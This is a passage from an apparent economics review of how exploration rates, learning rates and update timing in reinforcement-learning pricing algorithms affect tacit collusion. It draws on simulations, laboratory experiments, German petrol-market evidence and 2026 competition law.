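At g = 1.8, the average equilibrium exploration rate was 0.079. Two learners that explored at this rate and always preferred cooperation would earn about 3.54 each per round, compared with 3.6 if they never explored and 2 if they always defected. So in this case the random moves themselves lower the owners' payoffs only slightly, provided the learners keep preferring cooperation.

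Conjeaud extended the game to more players, with each receiving the average of its payoffs against all the others. At g = 1.8, payoffs fell as the number of players rose, even when every learner kept its exploration rate at 0.079. They fell much further, moving closer to the Nash level, when owners chose their own rates. Conjeaud's explanation is that one owner's exploration has less effect on cooperation in a larger group, so each owner risks less by exploring more.

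### Choosing every setting

Conjeaud concludes that letting firms choose their exploration rates freely will not prevent collusion, so regulators should control the learning technology itself. By contrast, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) find in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* that owners who choose their settings independently end up close to competitive prices. They argue that strong collusion requires the owners to coordinate their choices.

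In Carissimo and colleagues' model, each owner chooses a learning rate, an exploration rate of up to 0.5 and a discount factor, from ten possible values each. This gives 1,000 settings per owner and a million combinations, and they simulated each combination 40 times. The learners choose whole-number prices from 0 to 6 and can respond to the rival's last price, so they are not stateless. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and demand is 6 minus its price. In a single round, both sellers charging 1 is an equilibrium in which each earns 2.5, but each would earn 4.5 if both charged 3.

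Carissimo and colleagues found one equilibrium in the choice of settings, in which both owners chose α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and δ = 0.22. With seven possible prices, this exploration rate makes each seller depart from its greedy price in about 24% of rounds. Prices were noisy, and average profits were only slightly above the competitive level.

They also looked for pairs of settings at which neither owner could earn more without reducing the other's profit. In all these pairs, the two learners had different settings. Typically, one learned quickly, explored often and put a high weight on future profits, while the other learned slowly, explored little and put a low weight on them. The slower learner earned more, partly by exploiting the other's random prices. In Conjeaud's simulations, by contrast, the learner that explored more could exploit the other.

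The two papers disagree less about profits than their conclusions suggest. Conjeaud's theorem establishes only that owners earn more than the Nash payoff, possibly by a small amount. Both papers also find that independent owners choose substantial exploration, which limits collusion.

Conjeaud finds that two owners who never explore are in equilibrium, but Carissimo and colleagues find that they are not. Part of the reason may be that the papers measure success differently. Conjeaud counts only the long-run average, so an owner gets no credit for temporary gains from exploring against a rival that doesn't. Carissimo and colleagues average profits over all 40,000 rounds, so those gains count. Their learners also have a memory and fixed starting values, and their owners can change three settings instead of one.

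The way owners measure success affects how much exploration they choose. Carissimo and colleagues repeated their analysis with exploration switched off after training and judged the learners by the prices they had learned to set. Owners then chose a higher exploration rate, 0.44, and a discount factor of 0.99, because exploration during training no longer lowered the measured results.

Carissimo and colleagues suggest that regulators could use price data to detect coordination between owners. Noisy prices that are similar for both sellers and close to the competitive level would be consistent with independent choices. Steady high prices or regular price cycles would suggest that the owners had coordinated their settings.

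Conjeaud's results cast doubt on this test. Two owners who independently choose not to explore can end up with steady high prices, and neither would gain by changing its exploration rate. Carissimo and colleagues also treat gradually falling exploration as evidence of coordination, although they simulated only constant rates. They acknowledge that no one knows much about the pricing algorithms companies use, which is a more basic obstacle.

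Firms may also choose different kinds of pricing algorithms. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, derive conditions under which one retailer adopts a reinforcement learning algorithm and its competitor adopts a rule-based one. They warn that such pairs can also collude. Conjeaud's theorem does not apply here because it assumes that both firms use Q-learning.

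## Simulated markets in which exploration fades

In most pricing simulations, sellers start by choosing prices at random, and their exploration rate then falls towards zero. The rule for lowering the rate, called the exploration schedule, determines how many exploratory moves the sellers make and how often both explore in the same round. The schedule can decide the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, because one seller exploring alone can end cooperation, but defection can end only when both explore at once.

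### What a falling exploration rate does

The counting argument for rare exploration also works when the exploration rate falls over time. The version below is derived from the published proofs but is not itself a published theorem. It assumes two stateless ε-greedy learners with a fixed learning rate and Q-values of finite precision. Both follow the same exploration schedule, which does not depend on what happens in the game.

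In each round, a learner makes an exploratory move with probability ε/2, and both do so with probability ε²/4. Adding up these probabilities over all rounds gives the expected number of single and joint moves. If the sum is finite, such moves eventually stop. If it is infinite, they never stop, because the learners explore independently in each round. (These two facts are the Borel–Cantelli lemmas of probability theory.)

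| Exploration rate in round t | Single exploratory moves | Joint exploratory moves | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√t | never stop | never stop | defection in a share of rounds that approaches 100% |
| 1/t | never stop | eventually stop | permanent mutual defection, apart from lone exploratory moves |
| 1/t² | eventually stop | eventually stop | play freezes in cooperation or defection |
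| exp(−βt) | eventually stop | eventually stop | play freezes in cooperation or defection |

With ε = 1/t, the learners eventually defect permanently. The probability of two exploratory moves in the same round, or within a few rounds of each other, is of order ε², so such pairs eventually stop occurring. From then on, greedy play always settles before the next exploratory move. Single exploratory moves cannot end defection, but Xu and Zhao prove that some sequence of them leads from any cooperative state to defection. Since single moves never stop, the learners eventually follow such a sequence.

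How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the learning rate. At α = 1, one lone defection ends it. A pair that is cooperating in round 1,000 has an even chance of still cooperating in round 2,000, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of cooperating without a break until round 1,000,000. A pair that is defecting in round 1,000 has about a one-in-4,000 chance of ever returning to cooperation. At α = 0.05, ending cooperation in the example game takes twenty lone defections by the same learner, and under this schedule a learner makes that many only while the number of rounds grows by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷. In theory cooperation still ends eventually, but it would last longer than any simulation could run.

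Pricing studies usually use the exponential schedule exp(−βt), where β sets how fast exploration fades. Each learner makes about 1/β random picks in total. Lone exploration still outlasts joint exploration. When the learners can expect only one more round in which both explore by cooperating, a cooperating learner can still expect to make about √(2/β) lone defections, which is about 14 when β = 0.01 and about 700 when β = 0.000004. At α = 0.05, the fast schedule would therefore tend to lock in cooperation, while the slow one gives Q(D) ample time to overtake Q(C).

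Even then, defection isn't certain, because both learners may return to cooperation together. In the game most favourable to cooperation, nearly all of Waltman and Kaymak's pairs at α = 0.05 were still cooperating after exploration had faded.

### What a falling learning rate does

If the learning rate falls too, each exploratory move changes the Q-values less. Suppose that α and ε are both 1/t. A lone defection in round t has a probability of about 1/(2t) and closes a fraction 1/t of the gap between Q(D) and the temptation payoff. On average, all the lone defections after round 1,000 together close only about 1/2,000 of the gap. A pair with Q(C) = 10 and Q(D) = 3 in that round will almost certainly always prefer cooperation, even though both learners never stop testing defection.

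A learner can avoid this by counting the trials of each action separately and using α = 1/n for the nth trial. With δ = 0, each Q-value is then the plain average of all payoffs from that action. The average still changes slowly after a long history. If a learner has defected 100 times for an average of 3, it needs 175 lone defections with a payoff of 14 to raise the average to 10, and if it has defected 1,000 times, it needs 1,750.

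*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* sets out the convergence theorem for a single learner. The theorem requires learning rates that have an infinite sum but whose squares have a finite sum, as 1/n does. It also requires exploration to fade slowly enough that the learner tries every action infinitely often. An exponential schedule violates this exploration condition, so it does not guarantee that even a lone learner will find the best action.

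Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (*The Illusion of Collusion*, 2024) study learners that estimate each action's value as the plain average of its past payoffs. They prove that if both learners explore at constant rates, however small, defection ends up with the higher average for both. But Banchio and Mantegazza's flow model allows lasting cooperation at a constant exploration rate. The results differ because of the learning rates. Under plain averaging, the action a learner takes less often has the higher learning rate, since it has fewer past trials. This makes up for its rarer updates, so both estimates adjust at about the same speed. By Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem, equal speeds lead to the dominant action, defection.

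Douglas and colleagues find that either cooperation or defection can last when exploration fades exponentially. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with S set to zero, slowly fading exploration usually led to cooperation if R/4 was greater than P. Learners that prefer defection early in the run cooperate only when they explore, and then only about half the time. The exploration rate falls from 1 to 0 and averages about one half over the rounds in which a learner explores. The other learner therefore cooperates in about a quarter of those rounds, so the average payoff from cooperating is about R/4.

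In the example game, this average is 2.5. Mutual defection earns 3, so the learners keep defecting. If it earned 2 instead, the average for defection would eventually drop below 2.5, and the learners would switch to cooperation with hardly any exploration left to disrupt it. Douglas and colleagues point out that early competition can lead to cooperation later, which makes early prices a poor guide for a regulator.

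More exploration is safer if it ends abruptly and the learners then commit permanently to one action. Defection earns more on average against an opponent that plays at random, and the learners are less likely to misjudge this the longer they both explore. By Douglas and colleagues' approximation, the probability that both commit to cooperation halves with about every 12 extra rounds of exploration.

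Exploration without randomness has the opposite effect. Upper confidence bound algorithms add a bonus to the estimates of actions they have rarely tried and take the action with the highest total. Two identical copies make the same move in almost every round, so they rarely observe the payoff from defecting alone. Douglas and colleagues prove that such copies always end up preferring cooperation, given a reasonable setting for the bonus. When the two learners had different bonus settings, 41% of 73,000 simulated games still ended that way.

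### The simulations of Calvano and colleagues

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for later work on pricing. Its two sellers offer similar but not identical products and choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the one-shot Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each seller remembers both prices from the previous round, so it has 3,375 Q-values to learn, one for each combination of the 225 possible pairs of past prices and the 15 current prices.

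Exploration fades exponentially. In the main experiment, α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004. At that β, each seller makes about 250,000 random picks. Each Q-value gets only about 20 updates from purely random play, because an update counts as purely random when the seller's current price and both prices in the previous round were all picked at random.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of sellers until neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. The average profit gain was 85%, on a scale where 0% is the profit at the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 100% is the profit at the monopoly outcome. In 64% of the runs, both sellers settled on constant prices, though the two prices often differed. The rest ended in price cycles.

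The profit gain counts only what sellers earn after they have settled, which is why Carissimo and colleagues call exploration in such studies a "costless pre-game". With α = 0.125 and β = 0.00001, pairs took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, and by then the exploration rate had fallen to about 0.02%.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* explains why learning takes so long. If sellers always chose prices at random, 67,500 rounds would be enough to visit every Q-value 20 times. But a rival that picks prices at random does not punish undercutting, so a seller can't learn that undercutting brings punishment until its rival has mostly stopped exploring.

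To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of sellers that had settled and forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their earlier prices over the next five to seven rounds. When the forced cut was to the price with the highest immediate profit, it lowered the deviating seller's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases. After small cuts, both sellers went even lower in the next round, which suggests that prices weren't just drifting back to a resting point. The sellers never learned grim trigger, under which a single exploratory deviation can end cooperation.

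The pattern held more weakly in larger markets, where the profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers that had each settled with a different rival, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, even with exploration switched off.

### Incomplete learning or learned punishment?

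Prices can also be high because sellers fail to discover that undercutting is profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices among stateless sellers, which cannot punish rivals. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated battery operators whose algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. They argue that imperfect exploration could produce such outcomes without sophisticated strategies.

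*Less than meets the eye* applies this reading to Calvano and colleagues' market. Because exploration fades for all sellers at the same time, they may never correct the values they learned while their rivals were also experimenting. Lambin replicated the simulations and found prices above the Nash level even when the sellers had no memory. Lambin concludes that joint experimentation produces both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and that the punishments do not cause the high prices.

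Epivent and Lambin also found, in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, that learners punish price rises as well as price cuts, even when they have settled below the competitive price. A cartel has no reason to punish a member for raising its price, so this finding makes the price wars look less like deliberate discipline.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, reply that Asker and colleagues' result comes from an unusual way of exploring. Asker and colleagues' sellers started with very high Q-values for every price and always took the greedy action. They moved on from each price when it earned less than estimated, and stopped searching once they found one that matched its estimate.

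The reply compares this method with random exploration in a market where the unit cost is 1 and customers pay up to 2. The sellers had 15 prices to choose from, no memory and α = 0.3. With random exploration, β was 0.0004, which gave each seller about 2,500 random picks. Nearly all of 1,000 pairs then converged to the lowest price above cost, about 1.07, and none ended more than one price step higher. With high starting values and no random exploration, prices stayed well above cost.

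Calvano and colleagues then gave the sellers a memory of the last round and varied the discount factor. Punishment can deter a seller only if it gives weight to future profits. With random exploration, prices were competitive at low discount factors and rose only at higher ones. With high starting values, prices were high even when the discount factor was close to zero.

This is good evidence that memory and patience matter, but it doesn't settle the dispute over sellers without memory. In their 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues also found a small profit gain for such sellers, and attributed most of it to the coarse grid of prices. In his replication, Lambin takes prices above the Nash level among these sellers as a sign that punishment isn't needed. Xu and Zhao's simulations suggest that neither result will generalise, because the time prices take to become competitive varies so widely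 with α and δ.

If high prices came simply from too little exploration, letting exploration fade more slowly should lower them. Calvano and colleagues tested this by varying β so that the average number of purely random updates per Q-value ranged from 4 to about 450. The profit gain stayed between 70% and 90%, and it tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and α was low, though not at the extremes. Sellers also came closer to playing best responses when they explored more.

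This result is consistent with Lambin's theory. Under a slower schedule, both sellers explore more at the same time, so they only learn more precisely what each price earns against a rival that is also experimenting. The theory implies that prices should fall if only one seller explores, as they do in Lambin's model of entry by a second firm.

Calvano and colleagues' check for best responses gives stronger evidence of learned punishment. In about half of the runs in the main experiment, both sellers were playing a best response to each other. Across all runs, a seller could have gained only 0.2% on average by switching to its best strategy. A seller that fully understood its rival would therefore have had little or no reason to cut its price in these runs. Joint experimentation may well explain how the prices arose, but once they are in place, the rival's reaction makes undercutting unprofitable.

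High prices alone cannot show which of the two is causing them, even when sellers have memory. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds that such sellers can sustain high prices through grim-trigger policies or through what it classes as naive collusion. Meylahn and Schäfer avoid the problem of faded exploration by keeping the exploration rate constant, and still find that learners with memory can cooperate much of the time.

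### Updating every price at once

Under synchronous updating, a seller revises the Q-values of all its prices after each round, so it can learn that undercutting is profitable without exploring. In the example game at α = 0.05, a cooperating learner that also updates Q(D) raises it above Q(C) in twenty rounds without defecting.

Asker and colleagues' stateless sellers quickly learned the competitive price when they updated in this way. This agrees with Xu and Zhao's proof that greedy play with such updates always ends at the Nash equilibrium.

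The proof covers learners without memory. A seller with memory may know what a lower price would have earned this round but not how its rival would react in the next, so it could still conclude that undercutting doesn't pay. To update every price, a seller also needs information that many lack, including the rival's latest price and how customers would have responded to prices they never saw.

### When sellers change prices at different times

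Nearly all these simulations have both sellers set prices at the same moment. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, each seller instead changes its price at random times, and whenever one does, the other changes its own price at the same moment with probability q.

The stateless sellers in this study chose among 20 prices, with α = 0.1 and a constant exploration rate. Collusion weakened as q fell. At q = 0, average profits were comparable to the competitive level.

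Stateless learners need to return to cooperation together, and updating at different times prevents this. When the Q-value of the low price has dropped far enough, one seller raises its price, but the other keeps its low price until its own next update. The first seller earns little in the meantime, so its Q-value for the high price falls.

In a single run of one simulation with two prices, two sellers with ε = 0.2 moved at the same time (q = 1) for 100,000 updates and alternated between cooperation and defection. When the timing switched to q = 0, their Q-values fell steadily, and they ended up defecting most of the time.

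For sellers with memory, the effect depends on what they can see of their rival's prices. These sellers chose from 15 prices, with a discount factor of 0.95 and exploration that faded exponentially, and each made about a million updates. Some saw their rival's current price, and others saw only its average price since their own last update.

| What a seller sees | Profits when sellers never move together | Reaction to a forced price cut |
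|---|---|---|
| Rival's current price | still highly collusive | punishment followed by a return to high prices |
| Rival's average price since the last update | barely above those from random pricing | hardly any recognisable punishment |

To identify punishment, the study compared trained sellers' price paths after forced cuts with those of untrained learners. When the trained sellers saw only average prices and never moved together, a clustering algorithm could hardly distinguish the two groups. The evidence is more limited here than for stateless sellers because there were ten runs for each value of q, compared with 100.

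The study concludes that stateless collusion is unlikely in retail markets, where shops do not all set prices at the same time. Repeated auctions are different because all bidders act in the same round. A platform that wanted to discourage collusion could publish average prices instead of current ones, although sellers might still collect current prices from each other's websites.

### Faster learners

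Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed 850,000 rounds, which would take 97 years if sellers changed prices once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tests whether a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic, can learn to collude sooner in the same kind of market.

Soft actor-critic replaces the table of Q-values with two neural networks. The critic estimates the value of any price after any pair of past prices, so a single observation also changes its estimates for similar prices. The actor determines the probability with which the seller sets each price. The algorithm has no fixed schedule for lowering the exploration rate. It rewards the actor for keeping some randomness, but lets it explore less where one price is clearly best and more where the best price is uncertain.

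In 100 runs with two sellers, profits first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. After 50,000 rounds, or almost six years of hourly prices, the average profit gain was about 30%, well below the 85% that Q-learners reached and below the 40% that two sellers would gain by choosing prices at random.

The study then switched off exploration and forced one seller at a time to undercut for one round. Undercutting was unprofitable in 36% of tests. In those cases, the rival punished the undercutting seller for about one round, and both sellers gradually returned to high prices. When undercutting was profitable, the gain was usually a few hundredths of a percent or less.

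The 36% figure is weak evidence of collusion by itself. After only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of deviations were unprofitable, because a seller near the one-shot equilibrium has little to gain by changing its price. The combination of higher prices and visible punishment in the successful runs is stronger evidence. With three sellers, the average profit gain was about 25%, and 30% of deviations were unprofitable.

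These results also show that updating many estimates at once does not rule out collusion. Like the better-informed sellers in Asker and colleagues' work, the critic revises its estimates for all prices together, but it learns only from profits the seller has earned.

Another algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months if prices are set hourly. Sellers using it charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a competitor could have undercut them without being punished.

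## Evidence from laboratories and real markets

Economists can observe prices in real markets, but they rarely see the programs that set them, let alone how often those programs explore. In a laboratory, they can choose the program, compare it with people playing the same game, and see how people behave when given the option to use it.

### People and Q-learners in the same games

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared memory-one Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R at 32, 40 or 48 and the discount factor δ at 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. For people, δ was the probability that the game would continue for another round. Kasberger and colleagues recruited 240 participants for the four games with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9, and took the human results for the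 other eight from earlier experiments.

The learners used α = 0.15 and an exploration rate that faded exponentially, as in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. In each game, 1,000 pairs trained until they settled, then played 1,000 more rounds without exploring or learning. The table gives the share of cooperative moves in six of the games. The last two columns differ in how slowly exploration faded, measured by the average number of purely random updates per Q-value.

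| R | δ | People | Learners, 20 random updates | Learners, 1,000 random updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 48 | 0.9 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

With 20 random updates, people cooperated more than the learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. With 1,000 random updates, the learners cooperated significantly more than people in the two games with δ = 0.95 and R of at least 40. Longer exploration made cooperation more common where the rewards for it were high and less common elsewhere.

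Part of the reason is that learners that explored more were more likely to find win-stay lose-shift where it is an equilibrium. With R = 32, it is never an equilibrium, because a defector gains 18 at once and loses only 7 in the single round of punishment. Kasberger and colleagues describe it as an equilibrium at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, but these payoffs rule that out. With R = 40, it is an equilibrium if δ is above 0.67. Meylahn and Schäfer's stricter boundary, which assumes constant exploration, predicts defection at R = 40 for every discount factor. The 85% cooperation at δ = 0.95 suggests that this boundary does not apply to learners whose exploration fades.

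People and learners also used different strategies to cooperate. In the four new games, tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. Learners with 20 random updates often settled on lose-shift, under which a pair cooperates only every other round. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, 64% of these learners played it. Among learners with 100 or more random updates, win-stay lose-shift was the most common strategy in these four games.

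The comparison between learners and people depends on matching, because each learner kept the same partner throughout, while people met a new partner in each game. When Kasberger and colleagues put learners in groups of ten and changed partners after every game, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Competing sellers usually face the same rivals for a long time, so fixed pairs are probably the better guide to pricing.

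The figures also include the learning period for people but not for the programs. People's rates include their first attempts, and people played at most about 15 games, or about 300 rounds at δ = 0.95. The programs normally trained until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds.

### Letting people choose the algorithm

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people decide whether to use a collusive program. Their 300 participants played in pairs as sellers and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was no higher than 4. Each participant played five games with changing opponents, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

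The program was a Q-learner that had trained against other learners in simulation and no longer explored or updated its Q-values. It had learned a form of win-stay lose-shift: it charged 4 if both sellers had just charged 4 or both had just charged 1, and otherwise it charged 1. A third of the participants set prices without it, a third could let it set all their prices for a whole game, and a third could follow or override its advice.

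| What participants could do | Average market price, first game | Average market price, last game |
|---|---|---|
| **Set prices themselves** | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| **Delegate fully** | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| **Take advice** | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the program, depending on the game and on whether they could override it. Yet by the last game, prices were significantly lower in both groups with access to the program than in the group without it.

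Under full delegation, two programs always kept the price at 4, but after the first game only about a quarter of markets had two programs. In 44 of 127 mixed markets, where a person competed with a program, the person undercut the program by charging 3, then charged 1 so that the program would go back to 4, and repeated the cycle. A person who followed this cycle consistently would earn 105 per round on average, less than the 120 from always charging 4, and the program's user would earn 15. In the experiment, users who faced such cycles earned about 21 per round, compared with about 90 in the other mixed markets. Normann and colleagues conclude that the participants who undercut the program wanted to outperform their opponents. The low earnings discouraged users from adopting the program again.

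Participants who received advice often ignored it, especially during punishment. When the program recommended a price of 1, they charged more in 32% to 43% of cases. The program usually recommended 4 again only after both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, so these attempts to raise prices prolonged the punishment, in one case to 21 rounds.

Win-stay lose-shift recovers well from the isolated, random defections of an ε-greedy partner, but it did badly here because people deviated often and on purpose. A program that kept learning would probably have stopped returning to 4 against a persistent undercutter, because returning earned it nothing. The experiment tested a fixed strategy against people, so the result might differ for a program that still explores.

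### German petrol stations

The German petrol market offers evidence on software that sellers actually use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that in local markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all the stations adopted pricing algorithms. In their 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, when both stations adopted the algorithms, and did not change when only one did. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, report that a later version of the paper found a rise of almost 40% for two- and three-station markets.

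Assad and colleagues had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. They looked at four things:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how fast it responded to rivals
- how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices
- how strongly it reacted to local weather

For each of the four measures, they found the week with the sharpest break. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, around the time the software became widely available. The 2021 draft used three measures and classified about 30% of stations as adopters, so the share depends considerably on the choice of measures.

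Well-run stations might be more likely both to adopt the software and to earn high margins. To separate the software's effect from that of good management, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that a brand's support for the software is unrelated to conditions at any one station. This method works only if the brands made no other change at the same time that affected margins.

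Two further findings suggest that the software weakened competition. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithms learned that undercutting would be unprofitable.

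Ordinary Q-learning is unlikely to have produced this result from scratch. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, the stations changed prices about once an hour, or fewer than 9,000 times a year, while Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. Clark and Ershov explain that commercial programs first train on historical data, which could shorten the process. Faster algorithms could also have learned in that time. But a fixed rule can match price cuts without learning. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that simple rules that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium.

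Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can still cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that this rule increased average petrol margins by 5 to 6 cents per litre. Stateless learners need to return to high prices together, and the rule gives rivals a common time to do so. However, we cannot tell from an average over all stations whether this contributed to the increase.

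### Why prices don't reveal exploration

To measure an exploration rate from prices, a researcher has to separate exploratory prices from greedy ones, which is hard in a real market because the greedy price moves with costs, demand and rivals' prices. If a fuel station cuts its price for an hour and then raises it again, it may have explored, matched a competitor or reacted to a forecast. More frequent price changes, one of Assad and colleagues' signs of adoption, could come from any of these. If the greedy price never changed, the researcher could count how often the seller charged something else, which would be about 9% of rounds for a seller with 15 possible prices and ε = 0.1.

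Suppliers' descriptions are also inconclusive. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, examined the websites of 130 firms that sold 185 repricing products, programs that adjust online sellers' prices automatically. Suppliers advertised 101 of the products (55%) as using AI and 50 (27%) as self-learning. Normann and colleagues cite the 27% as a share of companies, but it is a share of products. It is not weighted by sales and excludes software that sellers develop for themselves. Calzolari and Hanspach could not inspect the code and warn that some claims may be exaggerated.

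Their description of the products does show which ones could resemble the learners in the theory:

| Kind of program | Exploration in the market | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rules**, such as staying €5 above the cheapest rival | none | none of the learning models |
| **Trained in simulation, then fixed** | none | learners whose exploration has ended |
| **Learns from live price tests** | continues | ε-greedy learners, if it picks test prices at random |
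| **Learns a model of customer demand** | varies | partly like synchronous updating |

Only the third kind is close to an ε-greedy learner with a constant exploration rate, and even then a supplier may limit tests to a narrow range of prices because a bad test price costs the seller money. Suppliers claimed that 74 of the 185 products learn how demand responds to price. Such a program can use a sale at one price to revise its estimates for others, so it can learn that undercutting would be profitable without trying a lower price.

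### What competition authorities could use

An authority with access to a firm's program could identify which prices were exploratory, because the program can record this, but outsiders could not. Clark and Ershov point out that a program's pricing rule is in its code, whereas the rules that human colluders follow are hidden. They suggest that authorities test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them. For a learning program, an inspector would also need the exploration schedule, the learning rate, the discount factor and a list of what the program observes about its rivals.

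Deciding what the exploration rate should be would be harder. In Kasberger and colleagues' games with R = 40, slower-fading exploration cut cooperation from 39% to 20% at δ = 0.9 but raised it from 55% to 85% at δ = 0.95. A rule that required more exploration could lower prices in one market and raise them in another. A high rate would also not be enough to clear a firm of suspicion, since owners who choose to explore a lot can still earn more than the competitive profit.

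Simulated tests could help an authority find out why prices are high, which is still disputed even for simulated sellers. The authority could hold one seller's program fixed and calculate the other seller's most profitable response. If the other seller could earn more by undercutting, it has not learned enough about its options, and letting it explore alone or giving it data on what other prices would have earned might lower prices. If the rival's retaliation would make undercutting unprofitable, more knowledge will not help, and the authority would have to change what the programs can observe or how they may respond.

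Clark and Ershov propose flagging algorithms that punish a rival's price cut. This would miss stateless programs, which can charge customers equally high prices without punishing anyone. Test results also depend on the opponent. Normann and colleagues' program would have held the price at 4 in a test against a copy of itself, but the price was often much lower when the program played against people.

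To estimate the harm to customers, an authority could adapt Meylahn and Schäfer's time-share measure and record the share of time prices are high and the size of the overcharge. An overcharge of 8 cents per litre on 40% of sales costs drivers as much as one of 3.2 cents on every sale. An authority that checked only whether prices had settled at a high level would miss the first case. The authority should also count the learning period, when prices may be lower or higher than those the programs settle on.

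### The law in 2026

Competition law still depends mainly on coordination between firms, and high prices alone do not prove coordination. In the United States, an agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal whatever its effect, as *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) notes, but there must be an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits concerted practices, a looser form of coordination. The European Union's note to the OECD, *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), explains that exchanging information can lead firms to a common understanding without an express agreement. MLex reports that an EU competition official, McCallum, believes the existing rules allow cases against algorithmic collusion, but the European Commission's investigations were still confidential when the law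 firm Paul, Weiss described them in 2026. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority announced an investigation on 2 March 2026 into three hotel chains that it suspects of sharing sensitive information through a data analytics provider, according to Conventus Law. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most jurisdictions firms would not break the law by independently adopting learning programs that reach high prices without communicating.

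Ramos Zaga (2026), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion Under Article 101 TFEU*, proposes to close this gap with a presumption of collusion that a firm could rebut only by showing that it had built auditable safeguards into its program. A log of exploratory prices could form part of that evidence, but the authority would still need to test whether undercutting is profitable, because the same exploration rate can accompany either high or competitive prices.
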